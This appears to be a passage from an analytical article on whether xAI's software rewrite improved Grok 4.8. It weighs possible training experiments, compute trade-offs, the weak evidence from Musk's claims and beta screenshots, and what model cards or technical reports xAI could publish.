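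The order of the runs can affect the answer. The new examples might raise the larger base's score by two points but the smaller one's by only half a point, perhaps because the smaller model can't yet follow the harder examples. Testing every combination of base, data and software would reveal this difference, but it would take eight runs before any extra updates. xAI would also have to repeat at least one run with a different random seed to see how much the score varies by chance.

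Run 2 doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because xAI may also have pretrained Grok 4.8's base on different text, with different software, or both. To separate these effects, xAI would have to pretrain more base models, which is far too expensive at two trillion parameters. It could instead pretrain models a hundredth of the size and assume that the pattern holds for large ones, but some numerical faults appear only on very large clusters.

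Only xAI can do any of this, because nobody else has the base models, the SFT examples or both sets of software. If it published Grok 4.8's parameters, as it did with Grok 2's, outsiders could run the model on SGLang and compare its probabilities with those from xAI's own service. That would test the new inference software for errors, but it wouldn't show how the rewrite affected training.

### More training for the same money

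Run 5 is the most plausible way for the rewrite to make Grok smarter. A model learns the same things from the same calculations whether they run in C++ or JAX. But C++ can reduce the computing time each RL update takes, and xAI can use the time saved for more updates, more attempts at each task or longer tasks.

The rewrite would then have produced the gain as a larger budget would, by allowing more training. A rival with 1.9 times as many GPUs could do the same extra training on slower software. Each update would probably also add less as training goes on, so the next 900 would add less than the two points in run 5.

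Waiting for the rewrite offsets some of the time it saves. Suppose the rewrite delayed RL by 51 days, the longest delay consistent with Musk's September forecast, and then made RL 1.9 times faster. After T days, the old software would have done T days of work and the new software 1.9 × (T − 51), so the new software would catch up after about 108 days. If Grok 4.8's RL would have taken less than that on the old software, xAI could have finished sooner by not waiting. With a tenfold speed-up, the new software would catch up after about 57 days.

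This calculation undervalues the rewrite. Musk called it only one reason for the delay, and xAI could use the GPUs for other models in the meantime. Grok 5 and later models can also use the new software without waiting for it to be written. The rewrite may well have been a good investment that did little for Grok 4.8.

The new code could also have affected Grok 4.8 through pretraining, if xAI used it there. But the growth from 2.1 trillion to 2.5 trillion parameters is weak evidence that it did. Training the larger model takes about 19% more operations if the amount of text and the share of parameters used per token stay the same. xAI could have done that on its old software by training for longer, for example 119 days instead of 100.

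### Early reports from testers

Big Hat Group described several variants of Grok 4.8 in beta but reported no scores, sample answers or testers' accounts. Musk's remarks are still the closest thing to a review. He admitted that Grok 4.8 isn't as good as Claude Opus 5.5. If that also holds on index v5, Grok 4.8 would score below 59. Such a score could still be a big improvement on Grok 4.7, but it would leave Grok behind the best models from the three leading companies.

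Musk's early claims can be impossible to check even after a release. In June, when Grok 4.5 was in private beta at SpaceX and Tesla, he wrote that early tests showed "performance close to, perhaps exceeding Opus", as quoted in IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). By August, Grok 4.5 had a score of 56 on the index of the time and Claude Opus 5 had 63. These scores don't prove him wrong, because he hadn't named a test, a version of Opus or an effort setting.

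Posts from beta users will probably come before any proper test, and a few impressive screenshots are weak evidence that Grok 4.8 is better. If the two models are equally good and a user tries ten tasks on both, there is about a 95% chance that Grok 4.8 will do better on at least three, and the user may post only those. The user may also have had a variant that xAI never releases, or an answer from another company's model. A useful report would include every task the user tried, the settings, several attempts at each task, and results for the same tasks on Grok 4.7.

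### What xAI could publish

A public model name, which developers put in their API requests, would help most in settling whether the two models differ. If the name always refers to the same checkpoint, independent testers can compare results and repeat one another's work. They would probably publish index scores and cost per task within days, without further help from xAI.

A model card for Grok 4.8 would cover safety and could confirm the model's size. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* is about 40 pages long and includes tests of jailbreaks, weapons requests, self-harm, honesty and sycophancy. It also describes the model as part of a "1.5T-scale" family, which confirms Musk's parameter count for Grok 4.6.

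xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes a detailed card for each frontier model, but the card doesn't always come out with the model. Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July that Grok 4 had been released without one. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no details of the results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than a month after Fortune's report.

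To show what the rewrite contributed, xAI would have to publish more than a name or a model card. It would need a technical report with the GPU-hours, the number of RL updates and the MFU on both the old and new software, preferably with runs like the five described above. Plotting test scores during RL against the number of updates, and then against GPU-hours, would answer much of the question. If the old and new software follow the same curve in the first plot but the new software's curve is higher in the second, the rewrite reduced the GPU-hours needed for training without changing what the model learned from each update.
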